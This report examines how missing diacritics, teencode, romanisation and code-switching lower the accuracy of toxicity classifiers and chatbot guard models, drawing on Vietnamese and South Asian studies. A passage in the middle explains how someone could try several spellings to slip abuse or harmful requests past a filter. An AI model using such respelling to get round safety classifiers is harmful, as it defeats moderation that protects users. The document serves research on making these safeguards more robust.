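# How missing diacritics, slang spelling, transliteration and code-switching affect safety classifiers

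## Informal writing and the systems that screen it

People who write online often depart from the standard spelling of their language. A Vietnamese commenter may leave off the accents, and a Hindi speaker may type in Latin letters and use an English word where it comes more easily. Automatic systems screen much of this writing, some to find abuse on social media and others to stop a chatbot from helping with something dangerous. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) observe in *BanglaShield*, a study of chatbot filters for Bangla, that developers typically build and test such filters on standard script, while Bangla speakers routinely write in Latin letters as well. The filters may therefore work less well on nonstandard writing, whether or not the writer is trying to evade them.

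### Four kinds of non-standard writing

Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet plus diacritics, marks added to letters to show tone and vowel quality. Many people leave them out, so that "cảm ơn" ("thank you") becomes "cam on". The unmarked spelling can be ambiguous, though a reader can usually work out the word from context. *ViSoBERT* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a language model for Vietnamese social media, shows that five tone marks turn the syllable "ngu" into five other words. *On the Use of Machine Translation-Based Approaches for Vietnamese Diacritic Restoration* (2017) cites an estimate that 95% of Vietnamese words carry marks, and that 80% of those become ambiguous without them. Place names are less often ambiguous. In *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test set built on Vietnam's 2025 redrawing of its administrative map, 17.5% of the old wards share their unmarked name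 with a ward whose name is different when marked.

Teencode is Vietnamese youth spelling that shortens or respells words, such as "ko" for "không" ("no" or "not"). *ViLexNorm* (Nguyen, Le and Nguyen, 2024), a collection of Facebook and TikTok comments with corrected versions, contains 53 non-standard spellings of that word. Whole messages can be written this way. One in Language Log's *Diacriticless Vietnamese, part 2* (2018) begins "Hn 2 vc mun dj choj oh cv thog nhat", which asks whether a husband and wife want to go out to Thống Nhất park today. Vietnamese readers could decode the message but disagreed about a lone "p" later in it, which one read as "bác" (an older person) and another as "bạn" (a friend).

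Romanised text uses Latin letters to write a language that has a different native script. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) gives the Hindi example "aap kaise hain" ("how are you?"), which is written आप कैसे हैं in Devanagari, the script of standard Hindi. The vocabulary and grammar stay Hindi. Spelling varies more than in the native script. In Roman Urdu, the word for "what" can be spelled "kia", "kya" or "keeya", according to *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025). However, a University of Washington dissertation, *How, When, and Why Hindi-Urdu Speakers Use the Roman Script* (2026), found remarkably consistent matches between letters and sounds. Even if writers agree on what each letter stands for, a classifier may still encounter three spellings of a common word.

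Code-switching means mixing two or more languages in one message. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user of an Indian maternal health service who wrote "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye", asking what one should do in the eighth month. The question departs from standard Hindi in three ways: it includes the English word "month", it is romanised, and it shortens "karna" ("to do") to "krna". The Vietnamese message about the park has neither diacritics nor standard spelling. Experiments that change only one of these features at a time make its effect easier to isolate, but the text they test is tidier than what people type.

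### How common they are

The best count is of romanised text in health messages. Khullar and colleagues drew 3,153 WhatsApp messages from about 133,000 conversations with the maternal health service, and put the romanised share at 83% for Hindi and 73% for Telugu. (Their own table has 702 romanised messages out of 860 for Hindi, which is nearer 82%.) The same table works out at 64% for Punjabi, 45% for Kannada, 41% for Nepali and 39% for Marathi, so the share varies too much by language to generalise about Indian users. The messages also come from one organisation, whose users are mostly mothers, pregnant women and caregivers, and the researchers chose them to cover a range of languages and message lengths, so the percentages can't safely be applied to insults on a video platform. *The Invisible Gap* takes its 83% and 73% figures from Khullar and colleagues, so it doesn't provide a second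 measurement.

The evidence is weaker for Hindi and Urdu on social media. The Washington dissertation reports that most of its participants use the Roman script, and *Hate Speech Detection in Roman Urdu* (2021) asserts that most Urdu speakers do but gives no count.

Vietnamese researchers describe missing diacritics without measuring how common they are. The *ViSoBERT* paper says only that "many users" comment without them, and *ViAdminShift* says only that users "often" do. The *ViLexNorm* corpus contains 20,061 non-standard words in 10,467 sentences, or nearly two per sentence, but it excludes every sentence that needed no correction. It therefore shows how many non-standard words occur in sentences that have at least one, not what share of comments contain them. The same gap exists for code-switching in Vietnamese. *Vietnamese Complaint Detection on E-Commerce Websites* (2021) mentions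 product reviews with a few English words mixed in but doesn't report how common they are.

A ten-point drop in a classifier's performance on unaccented text does serious damage if a third of comments lack accents, but fairly little if one in a hundred does. These sources do not show which figure is closer for Vietnamese.

### Why people write this way

Keyboards are a big reason people write this way. *Hate Speech Detection in Roman Urdu* notes that Urdu has 40 letters and an English keyboard has 26. Vietnamese typists have to install an input method and learn its rules. Under Telex, a common one, the letter "ở" takes three keystrokes (o, w, r), which may be why the message about the park has "oh" instead.

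The other practical reason is speed. In Tuoi Tre News' *OMG! Young Vietnamese abuse English Internet acronyms, adopt them in daily life*, a student in Ho Chi Minh City explains that comments typed with conventional spelling arrive late, sometimes after the conversation has changed topic.

Writing this way then becomes a habit. *Context based Roman-Urdu to Urdu Script Transliteration System* (2021) reports that people avoid the Urdu script even where they could use it, and attributes this to devices with English as the default interface. The habit isn't limited to young people. A Vietnamese reader told Language Log that the government often sends mass text messages without diacritics to every number in the country.

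Writers also choose informal spellings for social reasons. Another of Language Log's readers writes "hem" for "không" only to close friends, because it sounds friendly. Students told Tuoi Tre News that they wanted to "create our own niche". The spellings also change over time, and Travellive, a Vietnamese outlet, lists "khum" among the newer ways of writing "không". Participants in the Washington dissertation said that Roman script was easier or more socially acceptable, though many who used it had a low opinion of it.

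Some people do respell words to get past a filter. Hoang, Luu and colleagues (2023) gave the annotators of *ViHOS*, a dataset of Vietnamese comments with the abusive passages marked, a list of difficult cases. The list separates tricks aimed at detection systems from unaccented comments, misspellings and mixed languages. But people who change a spelling on purpose are not always trying to evade moderation, and the text alone will often not show whether they are. Some of the misspellings on the list deliberately mock a regional accent. The students in Tuoi Tre News thought an acronym made a swear word more polite, though it also disguises the word from readers and quite possibly from a classifier. Hoang and colleagues do not report how many comments fall under each category.

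### Three systems, three decisions

A toxicity classifier labels posts and comments, and the platform then decides whether to hide each one, leave it up, or queue it for a person. Hoang and colleagues expect human moderators to review what the classifier has tagged. On ViHSD, the standard Vietnamese dataset, the classifier chooses among three labels (clean, offensive and hate).

A guard model is a separate classifier attached to a chat model. It checks the user's prompt before the chat model answers, and some guards check the answer too. It classifies a prompt by whether the request is safe to pass on, rather than whether the wording is rude. Kabir and colleagues use four levels, with "Safe" and "Offensive" for prompts that ask for no harmful help and "Harmful" and "Severe" for prompts that do. This report uses *safety classifier* for both guard models and toxicity classifiers.

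Developers train the chat model itself to refuse certain requests, so refusal needs no separate program, and the decision appears in the model's reply. Refusal also has a different aim from toxicity classification. A toxicity classifier should flag an insult, but when someone types one into a chatbot without asking for anything harmful, Kabir and colleagues count a useful reply as correct and a refusal as a mistake.

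The guard screens a request before the chat model answers or refuses it. The product gives a harmful answer only if the guard misses the request and the chat model then complies, so the failure rate of one layer is not the failure rate of the whole product.

### The measures

Accuracy is the share of all messages that get the right label. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are abusive. Recall is the share of abusive messages that are flagged. F1 combines precision and recall, as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is closer to the lower of the two when they differ. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

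The choice among these matters because abuse is rare. In an invented example, a classifier screens 100 messages, 90 acceptable and 10 abusive, once in standard spelling and once without diacritics.

| Written form | True label | Labelled abusive | Labelled acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Abusive (10) | 8 | 2 |
| Standard | Acceptable (90) | 6 | 84 |
| Unaccented | Abusive (10) | 4 | 6 |
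| Unaccented | Acceptable (90) | 2 | 88 |

Accuracy is 92% both times (8 + 84, then 4 + 88), but recall on abuse has halved, from 80% to 40%. Precision has risen from 57% to 67% because the classifier now flags fewer messages of both kinds. Macro-F1 falls only from 0.81 to 0.73, although the number of missed insults triples. A classifier that started flagging more harmless messages could show the same drop in macro-F1, so one needs the recall, or the table itself, to tell which fault caused it.

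A single score can mislead on real datasets too. In the training part of the Vietnamese hate speech dataset that Nguyen and colleagues used for *ViSoBERT*, about 83% of comments are clean. On data with that mix, a program that called every comment clean would score 83% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 30. Their model reached 88.51% accuracy and 68.77 macro-F1, and the macro-F1 is a much better guide to what it learned. In *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?*, Ha, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested GLiNER, a small general-purpose classifier, which labelled 6,678 of 6,680 comments as hate. It missed almost no hate, but its accuracy was 10%, which made it useless.

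The main metric for guard models is the unsafe-as-safe rate, the share of unsafe prompts that a classifier labels safe. With two labels, this equals one minus recall. In the table above, it is 20% and then 60%, treating "abusive" as "unsafe". With four labels, the rate doesn't count some errors, such as when a guard labels a severe request merely offensive. Kabir and colleagues report a second rate, for prompts placed at too low a level, to catch those cases.

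Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that succeed against a chat model, but researchers define success differently. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in romanised Hindi. It declines 70, misunderstands 20 and answers off topic, and gives real help with 10. The rate is 30% if every non-refusal counts as a success, but 10% if only real help does. Informal spelling makes confused replies more likely, so this choice matters more here than in tests on standard English. Kabir and colleagues instead measure compliance with harmful requests, which is closer to the stricter rule. They used two language models as judges, which agreed on whether the behaviour was appropriate for 81.9% of responses, and a third model settled the disagreements. This level of disagreement is a reason for some caution about small differences between written forms.

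Over-refusal is the opposite error, declining or blocking a harmless request. It gets less attention, and a low rate may only mean that the harmless requests in the test were easy to classify. In the same study, chat models acting as classifiers flagged only 0.8% of safe Bangla-script prompts. But 576 of the 698 safe prompts were customer-support requests made from product reviews, and a filter is unlikely to flag a complaint about a late parcel. A later part of the study tested the chat models' own answers but left out the safe prompts, so it could not measure over-refusal.

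### Ordinary writing and deliberate evasion

Papers on the subject tend to conflate whether ordinary informal writing lowers detection with whether someone can exploit that weakness on purpose. A result that answers one question can leave the other open.

To study ordinary writing, a researcher needs to average over many messages that resemble what people really type. Collected messages are realistic, but people who write in Latin letters may also write about different things. Khullar and colleagues faced this problem when studying medical triage, where chat models did worse on romanised messages. They therefore ran a paired test, which gives a system the same items in two or more written forms so that only the writing differs. They had a model translate 453 health prompts into native-script and romanised versions. Romanised text still scored 5.4 points lower on average, a gap that differences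 in content could not explain.

Paired tests are limited because researchers have to create the second version of each prompt. Kabir and colleagues told a translation model to change only the script, and made their code-switched prompts by replacing between a third and a half of the words in each prompt. They acknowledge that replacing words this way does not reproduce the grammar of natural code-switching. Such tests are strong evidence that written form causes the errors, but weaker evidence of how many errors real users encounter.

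Someone who wants to evade a filter can try several spellings and keep whichever works. If a classifier misses a given abusive message 20% of the time in each of four written forms, and the misses are independent, at least one version will get through 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). The true figure will be lower, but still above 20%, because a message that is hard to catch in one form is often hard to catch in another. The average miss rate in paired tests is therefore roughly a lower bound on how often a deliberate evader can succeed.

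An adversary who wants a chat model's help may succeed less often than the safety classifier misses requests, because the chat model must also understand the request, agree to it and give a usable answer. A spelling odd enough to get past the classifier may also confuse the chat model, which can only be determined by checking the chat model's answers. Observing platforms can show whether people actually try such spellings, which laboratory tests cannot, though moderators see the attempts they catch more readily than the ones they miss.

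If a search can find a spelling of every abusive message that the classifier misses, the classifier is exploitable. But this result shows almost nothing about how the classifier treats someone who types "khong" because "không" is a nuisance to type on a phone.

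## How spelling changes the input a classifier receives

Software converts a message into numbers in several steps before a classifier scores it. A missing accent or a different alphabet can change the result of each step. The Vietnamese sentence "Bạn không ngủ" ("you aren't sleeping") and the same sentence without diacritics, "Ban khong ngu", are short enough to follow through every step.

### From characters to a score

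Computers store text as code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. In composed form, the usual one, the accented sentence takes 13 code points, counting the two spaces, because ạ, ô and ủ each have their own code point. Software can also store the sentence in decomposed form, where each of those letters is a plain letter followed by a separate mark, which brings the total to 16. The two forms look the same on screen. Normalisation, if the developers included it, converts both to one form.

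A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. The classifier looks up what it learned about each token in training, combines the results and produces a score for each label.

Suppose a classifier scores an insult 0.62 for "abusive" when it is written with accents and 0.41 when it is written without them. With a threshold of 0.5, the platform catches only the accented version. The same drop from 0.92 to 0.71 would not change the outcome. The early processing steps are easy to inspect, but inspecting them doesn't show whether a score will cross the threshold.

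### One letter, several encodings

Vietnamese letters often carry two marks, one for vowel quality and one for tone. The letter ậ can be encoded as a single code point, â plus a dot, ạ plus a circumflex, or a plain "a" followed by the two marks in either order. Unicode defines these sequences as equivalent and has four normalisation forms, each of which converts them to a single sequence. The two that matter most here are NFC, which combines letters and marks where possible, and NFD, which separates them and puts the marks in a fixed order.

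Without this step, a program treats two identical-looking words as different. In *Døñ’t Tòůčḥ Mý Dïąçŗıtīcs*, an opinion paper built on case studies, Gorman and Pinter (2025) measured the effect on a Hindi parser, a program that works out the grammar of sentences. The parser's data encoded the same dotted letter in two ways. Normalising the data, with no other changes, raised the parser's accuracy score from 87.09 to 87.38. That removes only about 2% of the errors, but the fix takes almost no effort.

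Normalisation does not remove all duplicates. Vietnamese has two conventions for placing certain tone marks, as in "Hòa" and "Hoà", and NFC does not merge them because the mark belongs to a different letter in each. The scoring programs in *ViAdminShift* have an extra rule for this and for dashes, though it changed only 147 of 121,324 labels. *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer for Sindhi* (2026) gives an Arabic-script example, in which two similar-looking code points for the letter heh are separate letters in Unicode. Some Yorùbá letters have no composed form, and Túbòsún (2026), in *Yorùbá in Unicode*, reports that the decomposed sequences behave differently across platforms and fail in searches.

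### Why đ survives accent removal

Programs usually strip diacritics by decomposing each character into a letter and its marks, then deleting the marks. This works for ô and ạ, and for the horn on ơ and ư. It fails for the Vietnamese đ and the Polish ł, which look like a letter plus a stroke but have no decomposition in Unicode. The Unicode Consortium says this is because "stroke" alone doesn't specify which part of the letter is crossed.

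The program therefore turns "đi ngủ" ("go to sleep") into "đi ngu", while a person typing without accents writes "di ngu". An experiment that relied on this method would test classifiers on spellings that hardly anyone uses. Ha and colleagues avoided this by converting their texts to NFC and then applying a letter map that includes đ.

Some models strip diacritics from all their input. Gorman and Pinter mention the original "uncased" versions of BERT, a widely used language model, which were trained on stripped text. A classifier built on one of these, with the matching tokeniser, receives "khong" whether the user types "không" or "khong". Missing diacritics therefore can't confuse it, except when a user types d for đ, which the tokeniser leaves unchanged. But text typed with diacritics becomes as ambiguous as text typed without them.

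Gorman and Pinter argue against stripping diacritics in most cases. One of their examples is GreekBERT, which learned from stripped text and does poorly at analysing word forms, "perhaps" because of the stripping. In Greek, the accent alone separates νόμος ("law") from νομός ("county"). They also cite a contrary result, in which the medical language model BioMistral defined Romanian medical terms better when they were written without diacritics, the more common spelling. A model may do best on whichever form it saw most in training.

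### "Không" and "khong"

Some simple classifiers count short sequences of letters instead of tokens. The three-letter sequences in "không" are khô, hôn and ông, while those in "khong" are kho, hon and ong. The words differ by only one letter, but it is the middle one, so it appears in every sequence and the words have none in common. If such a classifier learns from accented text that "không" can reverse an insult (as in "not stupid"), it can't apply that to "khong".

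How many three-character sequences "không" and "khong" share depends on the classifier and on how the text is encoded. Many classifiers add a marker at the start and end of each word, and the two spellings then share two of their five sequences. Without word markers, they share one sequence, "kho", if the text is in decomposed form, where the circumflex is a separate character after a plain "o". The teencode spelling "ko" is too short to contain any three-character sequence without markers.

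Ha and colleagues found that removing diacritics altered 98.10% of the texts and 18.28% of the characters across 13 Vietnamese classification tasks. Rewriting the texts in teencode, a Vietnamese slang spelling, altered 61.70% of the texts but only 2.14% of the characters. Removing diacritics reduced the classifiers' accuracy far more, but it also changed more than eight times as many characters, so the comparison can't show which kind of change does more harm per word.

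In the same measurements, removing diacritics changed 91.53% of the Vietnamese comments in the ViHSD hate speech test set. The other 8.47% had no diacritics to remove, so at most about one comment in twelve was written with all its diacritics left out. The true share is lower, because some comments, such as "ok", have no diacritics in any spelling. The 8.47% excludes comments that are missing only some of their diacritics.

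### "Bạn", "bắn" and the information that disappears

A classifier can learn "khong" from enough examples, because it nearly always stands for "không". "Ban" is harder because it could be "bạn" ("friend" or "you"), "bắn" ("shoot"), "bán" ("sell"), "bàn" ("table") or "bận" ("busy") without the diacritics. The phrase "ban toi" could mean "my friend" or "shoot me", and a classifier can tell which only from the surrounding words.

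The sentence about sleep has the same problem. "Ngủ" means "sleep" and "ngu" means "stupid", so "Ban khong ngu" can also be read as "you aren't stupid". Without "khong", a harmless remark that someone is asleep is spelled the same as an insult. *On the Use of Machine Translation-Based Approaches for Vietnamese Diacritic Restoration* gives another example, "Co ay rat dam dang", which describes a woman as either very capable or very lustful. Someone labeling that sentence as clean or offensive needs to know what came before it.

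The information lost when diacritics are removed can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The Vietnamese syllable "ma" has six tone variants: "ma" (ghost), "má" (mother, in the south), "mà" (but), "mả" (grave), "mã" (horse) and "mạ" (rice seedling). If all six were equally likely, removing the tone mark would lose log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. With vowel marks included, a plain "a" can stand for 18 letters, so removing all the marks could lose up to log₂ 18, or about 4.17 bits, although many of the 18 don't make a real word in a given syllable.

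Real words are not equally likely, which reduces the loss. In general, the loss in bits is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each variant. If one variant of "ma" accounted for 90% of uses and the other five for 2% each, the loss would be only 0.70 bits.

Context reduces it further. In the same paper on Vietnamese restoration, a translation program trained to put the marks back on news articles got 97.32% of words right. If errors were independent, about three in four ten-word sentences would be fully correct. Social media comments are probably harder, since they are shorter and less regular than news. Gorman and Pinter cite 2018 research in which over 40% of Vietnamese words were restored incorrectly, so how much context recovers seems to depend heavily on the system or the text.

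Yorùbá also marks tone with diacritics. In a million-word text collection, *Attentive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning for Diacritic Restoration of Yorùbá Language Text* (2018) found marks on 85% of words and two or more accented forms for 32% of the distinct unmarked spellings. The earlier 80% estimate for Vietnamese is much higher than this 32%, but the two figures may count words differently.

### How tokenisers break words up

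Most current language models use subword tokens. A common way to build the vocabulary is to start from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the pair that most often occurs together in a large sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as one token, but rare words and unusual spellings stay split into several, which is called fragmentation. A rare or unusually spelled insult might therefore reach the classifier as pieces that also occur in harmless words.

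Whether romanised text fragments more than native script depends on the tokeniser. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted tokens for about 10,000 Wikipedia strings in each of 12 South Asian languages, both in native script and as romanised by native speakers. The table gives the romanised count divided by the native-script count, so a value below 1 means that the romanised text produced fewer tokens.

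| Tokeniser | Urdu | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Sarvam-30B | 1.16 | 1.23 |
| Sarvam-1 | 0.30 | 1.76 |

Roman Urdu takes about half as many tokens as Urdu script with GPT-4's tokeniser, but 10% more with GPT-4o's. The last row, for Sarvam-1, has the widest gap between Urdu (0.30) and Hindi (1.76). Sarvam-1 comes from an Indian company, and its tokeniser handles Devanagari very efficiently but needs 7.4 times as many tokens for Urdu script as for English. Roman Urdu and Roman Hindi look much alike, so most of the gap comes from how efficiently the tokeniser encodes the native scripts. A guard model fine-tuned from one of these models normally keeps that model's tokeniser. The strings are carefully romanised formal text, and Arimbur and colleagues warn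 that results may differ for casual messages.

Removing diacritics doesn't always split text into more tokens. Gorman and Pinter counted tokens for one sample of text per language. With the tokeniser of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, a Spanish sentence went from 63 tokens to 62 without its accents, and an Arabic passage went from 62 to 28 without its vowel marks. Arabic writers normally omit these marks, so the passage without them was in the usual written form. The counts don't include Vietnamese, which is normally written with diacritics.

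Many classifiers cut off long messages at a fixed number of tokens, so token counts also affect how much of a message they process. Jamil, Rafi and Yu (2026), in *Token Cost Inequality*, compared Urdu script with Roman Urdu, which uses Latin letters, on three families of tokeniser and found that more characters of Roman Urdu fit within the same limit. A long message in Urdu script could therefore lose more of its ending than the same message in Roman Urdu.

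It's less clear that fragmentation causes wrong answers. Lundin et al. (2026) tested ten language models on exam questions in 16 African languages and found that more tokens per word predicted lower accuracy. But languages with many tokens per word also tend to have little training text, which would lower accuracy on its own. Arimbur and colleagues draw no conclusions about quality from their token counts, citing earlier research showing that fewer tokens alone don't make a model better.

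A tokeniser may use fewer tokens for romanised Hindi and still split its slang in unhelpful places. In *Do Tokenizers Fail on Informal Hindi Expressions?*, Ravikiran, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) measured how often tokenisers preserve an informal expression as a unit. The rate fell close to zero under romanisation for every tokeniser they tried.

### Lost, recoded and unstandardised text

Removing diacritics turns both "bạn" and "bắn" into "ban", and no rule can recover the original from the word alone. More training on unaccented text would help a classifier use context to guess the likelier word, but some messages have too little context for anyone to be sure which word was meant.

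A reversible transliteration keeps all the information in a text, but the new spelling may be unfamiliar to the tokeniser and split into more tokens. ITRANS, for example, is a fixed scheme for spelling Indian scripts on an English keyboard. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the developers' report on an Indian language model, found that ITRANS text needed 1.84 times as many tokens per word as native script on average across eight languages. Tamil rose from 2.3 tokens per word to 6.0. Because a program can convert ITRANS back to native script, a developer could do this before classifying the text.

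People who type Roman Urdu or Arabizi follow no standard spelling scheme. *Analysing Emergent Users' Text Messages Data and Exploring its Benefits* (2018) found that most Roman Urdu words in its collection of text messages had two spellings, and some had as many as 20. An Arabizi writer can spell "hello" as "marhaba" or "mar7aba", where the 7 stands for an Arabic letter that English lacks.

This variation leaves fewer training examples of each spelling. If a word occurs 1,000 times in five equally common spellings, a classifier that treats each spelling as a separate word has 200 examples of each. Different words can also share a spelling. In *A Clustering Framework for Lexical Normalization of Roman Urdu*, Khan, Karim and colleagues (2020) point out that "bahar" can mean "outside" or "spring", and that "had" ("limit") looks like the English verb. They also show that writers use "z" for four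 different Urdu letters. Roman Urdu therefore also loses some information, though Khan and colleagues regard the multiple spellings as the main problem. Romanisation can add information too, since writers often spell out short vowels that Urdu and Arabic script leave out.

Teencode falls between these cases. "Ko" is close to a simple recoding of "không", but "k" can also mean "thousand", as in a price.

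### What the input can and cannot predict

These differences lead to testable predictions. A classifier that strips all diacritics should give Vietnamese text the same score with or without them. Other classifiers, once trained on text without diacritics, should make most of their remaining errors on short messages and ambiguous words, both flagging harmless comments as abuse and missing insults. If a transliteration is reversible, converting the text back to its original script should fully restore accuracy. In Roman Urdu, classifiers should make more errors on rare spellings than on common ones.

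The size of the effect depends on what each classifier saw in training. In a small test, Ha and colleagues gave four classifiers 194 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The second sentence contained "không", and the only change was to respell it as "ko", "k" or a similar form. One classifier, LAYA, labelled 101 pairs as contradictions before the change and 61 afterwards. Another, Quyet, went from 114 to 110. Both are small models of almost the same size and received the same edits, so neither model size nor the change in spelling explains the difference.

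A chat model may process romanised text accurately and still refuse fewer harmful requests written that way, perhaps because its safety training used mostly standard text. Analysis of the input can't detect this drop in refusals.

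## Experiments on Vietnamese without tone marks

In October 2026, Ha and colleagues published the most detailed test so far of how missing diacritics affect Vietnamese classifiers. They gave four classifiers the same texts in standard spelling and in three altered versions.

### The same texts in four versions

The classifiers, JEV, LAYA, Quyet and GLiNER, are decision models, which pick a label from a list without writing free text. JEV runs on its developer's servers, and the other three are small open models with about 300 million parameters each. All four worked zero-shot, with no training on the task and no worked examples, only an instruction and a description of each label. The 13 tasks cover topics, emotions and customer requests as well as abuse.

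Ha and colleagues made each altered version separately from the original text. For teencode, a program replaced words found in a slang dictionary with short forms 80% of the time. For typing errors, it added Telex input mistakes, wrong diacritics, and swapped, missing or doubled letters. It also had a 5% chance of stripping all the marks from a word, so the typing errors overlap a little with the diacritic removal version, in which the program deleted every mark.

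The table gives each model's average macro-F1 in standard spelling and the change in each altered version. It covers 12 of the tasks, because Quyet accepts at most ten labels and the remaining task has 28.

| Model | Standard spelling | Diacritics removed | Typing errors | Teencode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 69.44 | −9.51 | −3.07 | −1.10 |
| Quyet | 54.05 | −15.47 | −4.54 | −0.47 |
| LAYA | 44.63 | −13.77 | −2.87 | −0.52 |
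| GLiNER | 31.26 | −14.75 | −3.94 | −1.01 |

Removing diacritics hurt every model far more than any other change, and it lowered the score in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and task.

The program wrote rather mild teencode, so the small losses on teencode are only limited reassurance. It left 51% of the comments in the hate speech dataset ViHSD unchanged. The text message about the park that Language Log quoted respells most of its words and also drops the diacritics. No version in the study combines teencode with missing diacritics.

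Accuracy can also fall sharply on particular words even when the average loss is small. In the 194 sentence pairs where only "không" ("not") changed to "ko" or a similar form, LAYA's accuracy fell from 67% to 45% and JEV's from 83% to 78%. Those pairs test logic rather than abuse, but "không" can also reverse the meaning of an insult.

### Results on hate speech

Two of the datasets contain abusive comments. ViHSD has 6,680 test comments, and UIT-ViCTSD has 1,000, labelled toxic or not. (The paper lists a third dataset, UIT-ViOCD, under hate speech, but it consists of customer complaints.)

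| Dataset | Model | Standard spelling | Diacritics removed | Typing errors | Teencode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViHSD | JEV | 59.68 | −16.07 | −4.97 | −2.39 |
| ViHSD | LAYA | 39.03 | −8.50 | −3.41 | −0.45 |
| ViHSD | Quyet | 16.36 | −5.93 | −1.38 | −0.34 |
| ViHSD | GLiNER | 6.25 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| UIT-ViCTSD | JEV | 70.09 | −8.23 | −2.60 | −0.62 |
| UIT-ViCTSD | Quyet | 68.74 | −15.83 | −4.71 | +0.29 |
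| UIT-ViCTSD | LAYA | 56.38 | −2.75 | −1.40 | −0.39 |
| UIT-ViCTSD | GLiNER | 50.90 | −3.81 | −1.95 | +1.41 |

Score losses alone are a bad basis for choosing a classifier. GLiNER loses the least on ViHSD and JEV the most, but GLiNER labels almost every ViHSD comment as hate, whatever the spelling. A program that labeled every comment as hate would score about 6.2, so GLiNER's score has little room to fall.

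Quyet's small loss on ViHSD is misleading for a similar reason. Ha and colleagues wrote the label descriptions in English, in Vietnamese and in both, and for the spelling tests they used whichever gave each model the best average across tasks. For Quyet this was Vietnamese, which works badly on ViHSD. Switching from English to Vietnamese descriptions made 1,247 of Quyet's correct labels wrong and only 147 wrong ones correct, leaving it right on about 13% of comments. Its macro-F1 fell by 14.23 points, nearly as much as JEV's fell when every accent was removed.

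LAYA does better in standard spelling, but without diacritics it drops to 30.53, about the score for labeling every comment clean. JEV is therefore the only one of the four whose ViHSD result is very informative about a working classifier. In standard spelling, it scored about five points below a version of PhoBERT, a Vietnamese language model, trained for the task, and it lost more than a quarter of its score when the diacritics were removed.

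UIT-ViCTSD allows a fairer comparison between models because JEV and Quyet start within 1.4 points of each other. Quyet loses almost twice as much as JEV without diacritics. Classifiers with similar scores on standard Vietnamese can therefore differ a lot on Vietnamese without diacritics, so a developer can't predict the second score from the first.

### Missed abuse and false alarms

Ha and colleagues also report that removing diacritics changed 19.57% of JEV's labels and more than half of LAYA's, averaged over the 12 shared tasks. For JEV, 11.73% of all labels went from right to wrong and 4.21% from wrong to right. The paper doesn't break these changes down by label for the hate speech datasets, so it is unclear whether the classifiers missed more insults or flagged more harmless comments.

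UIT-ViCTSD is small enough to show how much this matters. JEV's accuracy and F1 scores with English label descriptions fit only one set of counts, in which 110 of the 1,000 comments are toxic and JEV catches 42 of them while wrongly flagging 37 acceptable ones. The spelling test used bilingual descriptions, which scored slightly higher, so its counts would be a little different. Without diacritics, JEV scored 61.86. Starting from those counts, two quite different changes would produce a score close to that:

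| | Toxic comments caught (of 110) | Acceptable comments flagged (of 890) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard spelling, English descriptions | 42 | 37 | 69.3 |
| If JEV only missed more abuse | 26 | 37 | 61.7 |
| If JEV only raised more false alarms | 42 | 100 | 61.9 |

In the first case, people who leave out accents could get away with more abuse. In the second, a platform would hide many more of their harmless comments. The result may be a mixture of both.

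The same arithmetic is more conclusive for GLiNER, which caught only 6 of the 110 toxic comments in standard spelling. Without diacritics it scored 47.09, exactly the score of a program that never flags anything. GLiNER very probably stopped detecting toxic comments altogether, although its score fell by less than four points.

### How much text each change affects

Since diacritic removal changes far more of the text than the other alterations do, a fairer comparison divides each loss by the amount of text changed. For JEV on ViHSD, this gives:

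| Alteration | Characters changed | Macro-F1 points lost | Points lost per 1% of characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diacritic removal | 18.99% | 16.07 | 0.85 |
| Teencode | 3.30% | 2.39 | 0.72 |
| Typing errors | 7.23% | 4.97 | 0.69 |

JEV lost 6.7 times as much from diacritic removal as from teencode, but only about 1.2 times as much per changed character. Most of the difference therefore seems to arise because diacritic removal changes more characters, rather than because missing diacritics are especially harmful. This is still a problem in practice, since people who type without diacritics leave out nearly all of them.

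JEV's ratios are also similar on a dataset of emotions in social media posts (0.86 for diacritic removal, 1.02 for teencode and 0.83 for typing errors). On UIT-ViCTSD, though, JEV lost about half as many points per character to teencode as to diacritic removal (0.21 against 0.39). For LAYA and Quyet on ViHSD, the figure is about a third, but those models did so badly to begin with that I would not read much into their ratios.

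The comparison also depends on whether changes are counted by character or by word. Changing "không" to "khong" takes one character edit, while changing it to "ko" takes four. Teencode concentrates its edits in fewer words, so counting changed words instead of characters would make it look worse relative to diacritic removal, and might reverse their order for JEV.

Dividing like this also assumes that each additional missing accent does the same harm, but an older experiment gives reason to doubt that.

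### Removing some of the diacritics

When Nguyen and colleagues introduced ViSoBERT in 2023, they tested it on ViHSD with diacritics removed from 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the accented words in each comment. The table gives the macro-F1 of ViSoBERT and the two strongest rival models.

| Accented words stripped | ViSoBERT | PhoBERT | TwHIN-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.77 | 65.14 | 65.23 |
| 25% | 66.54 | 61.96 | 63.14 |
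| 50% | 65.25 | 59.40 | 55.22 |
| 75% | 65.12 | 58.37 | 52.24 |
| 100% | 64.87 | 55.43 | 51.32 |

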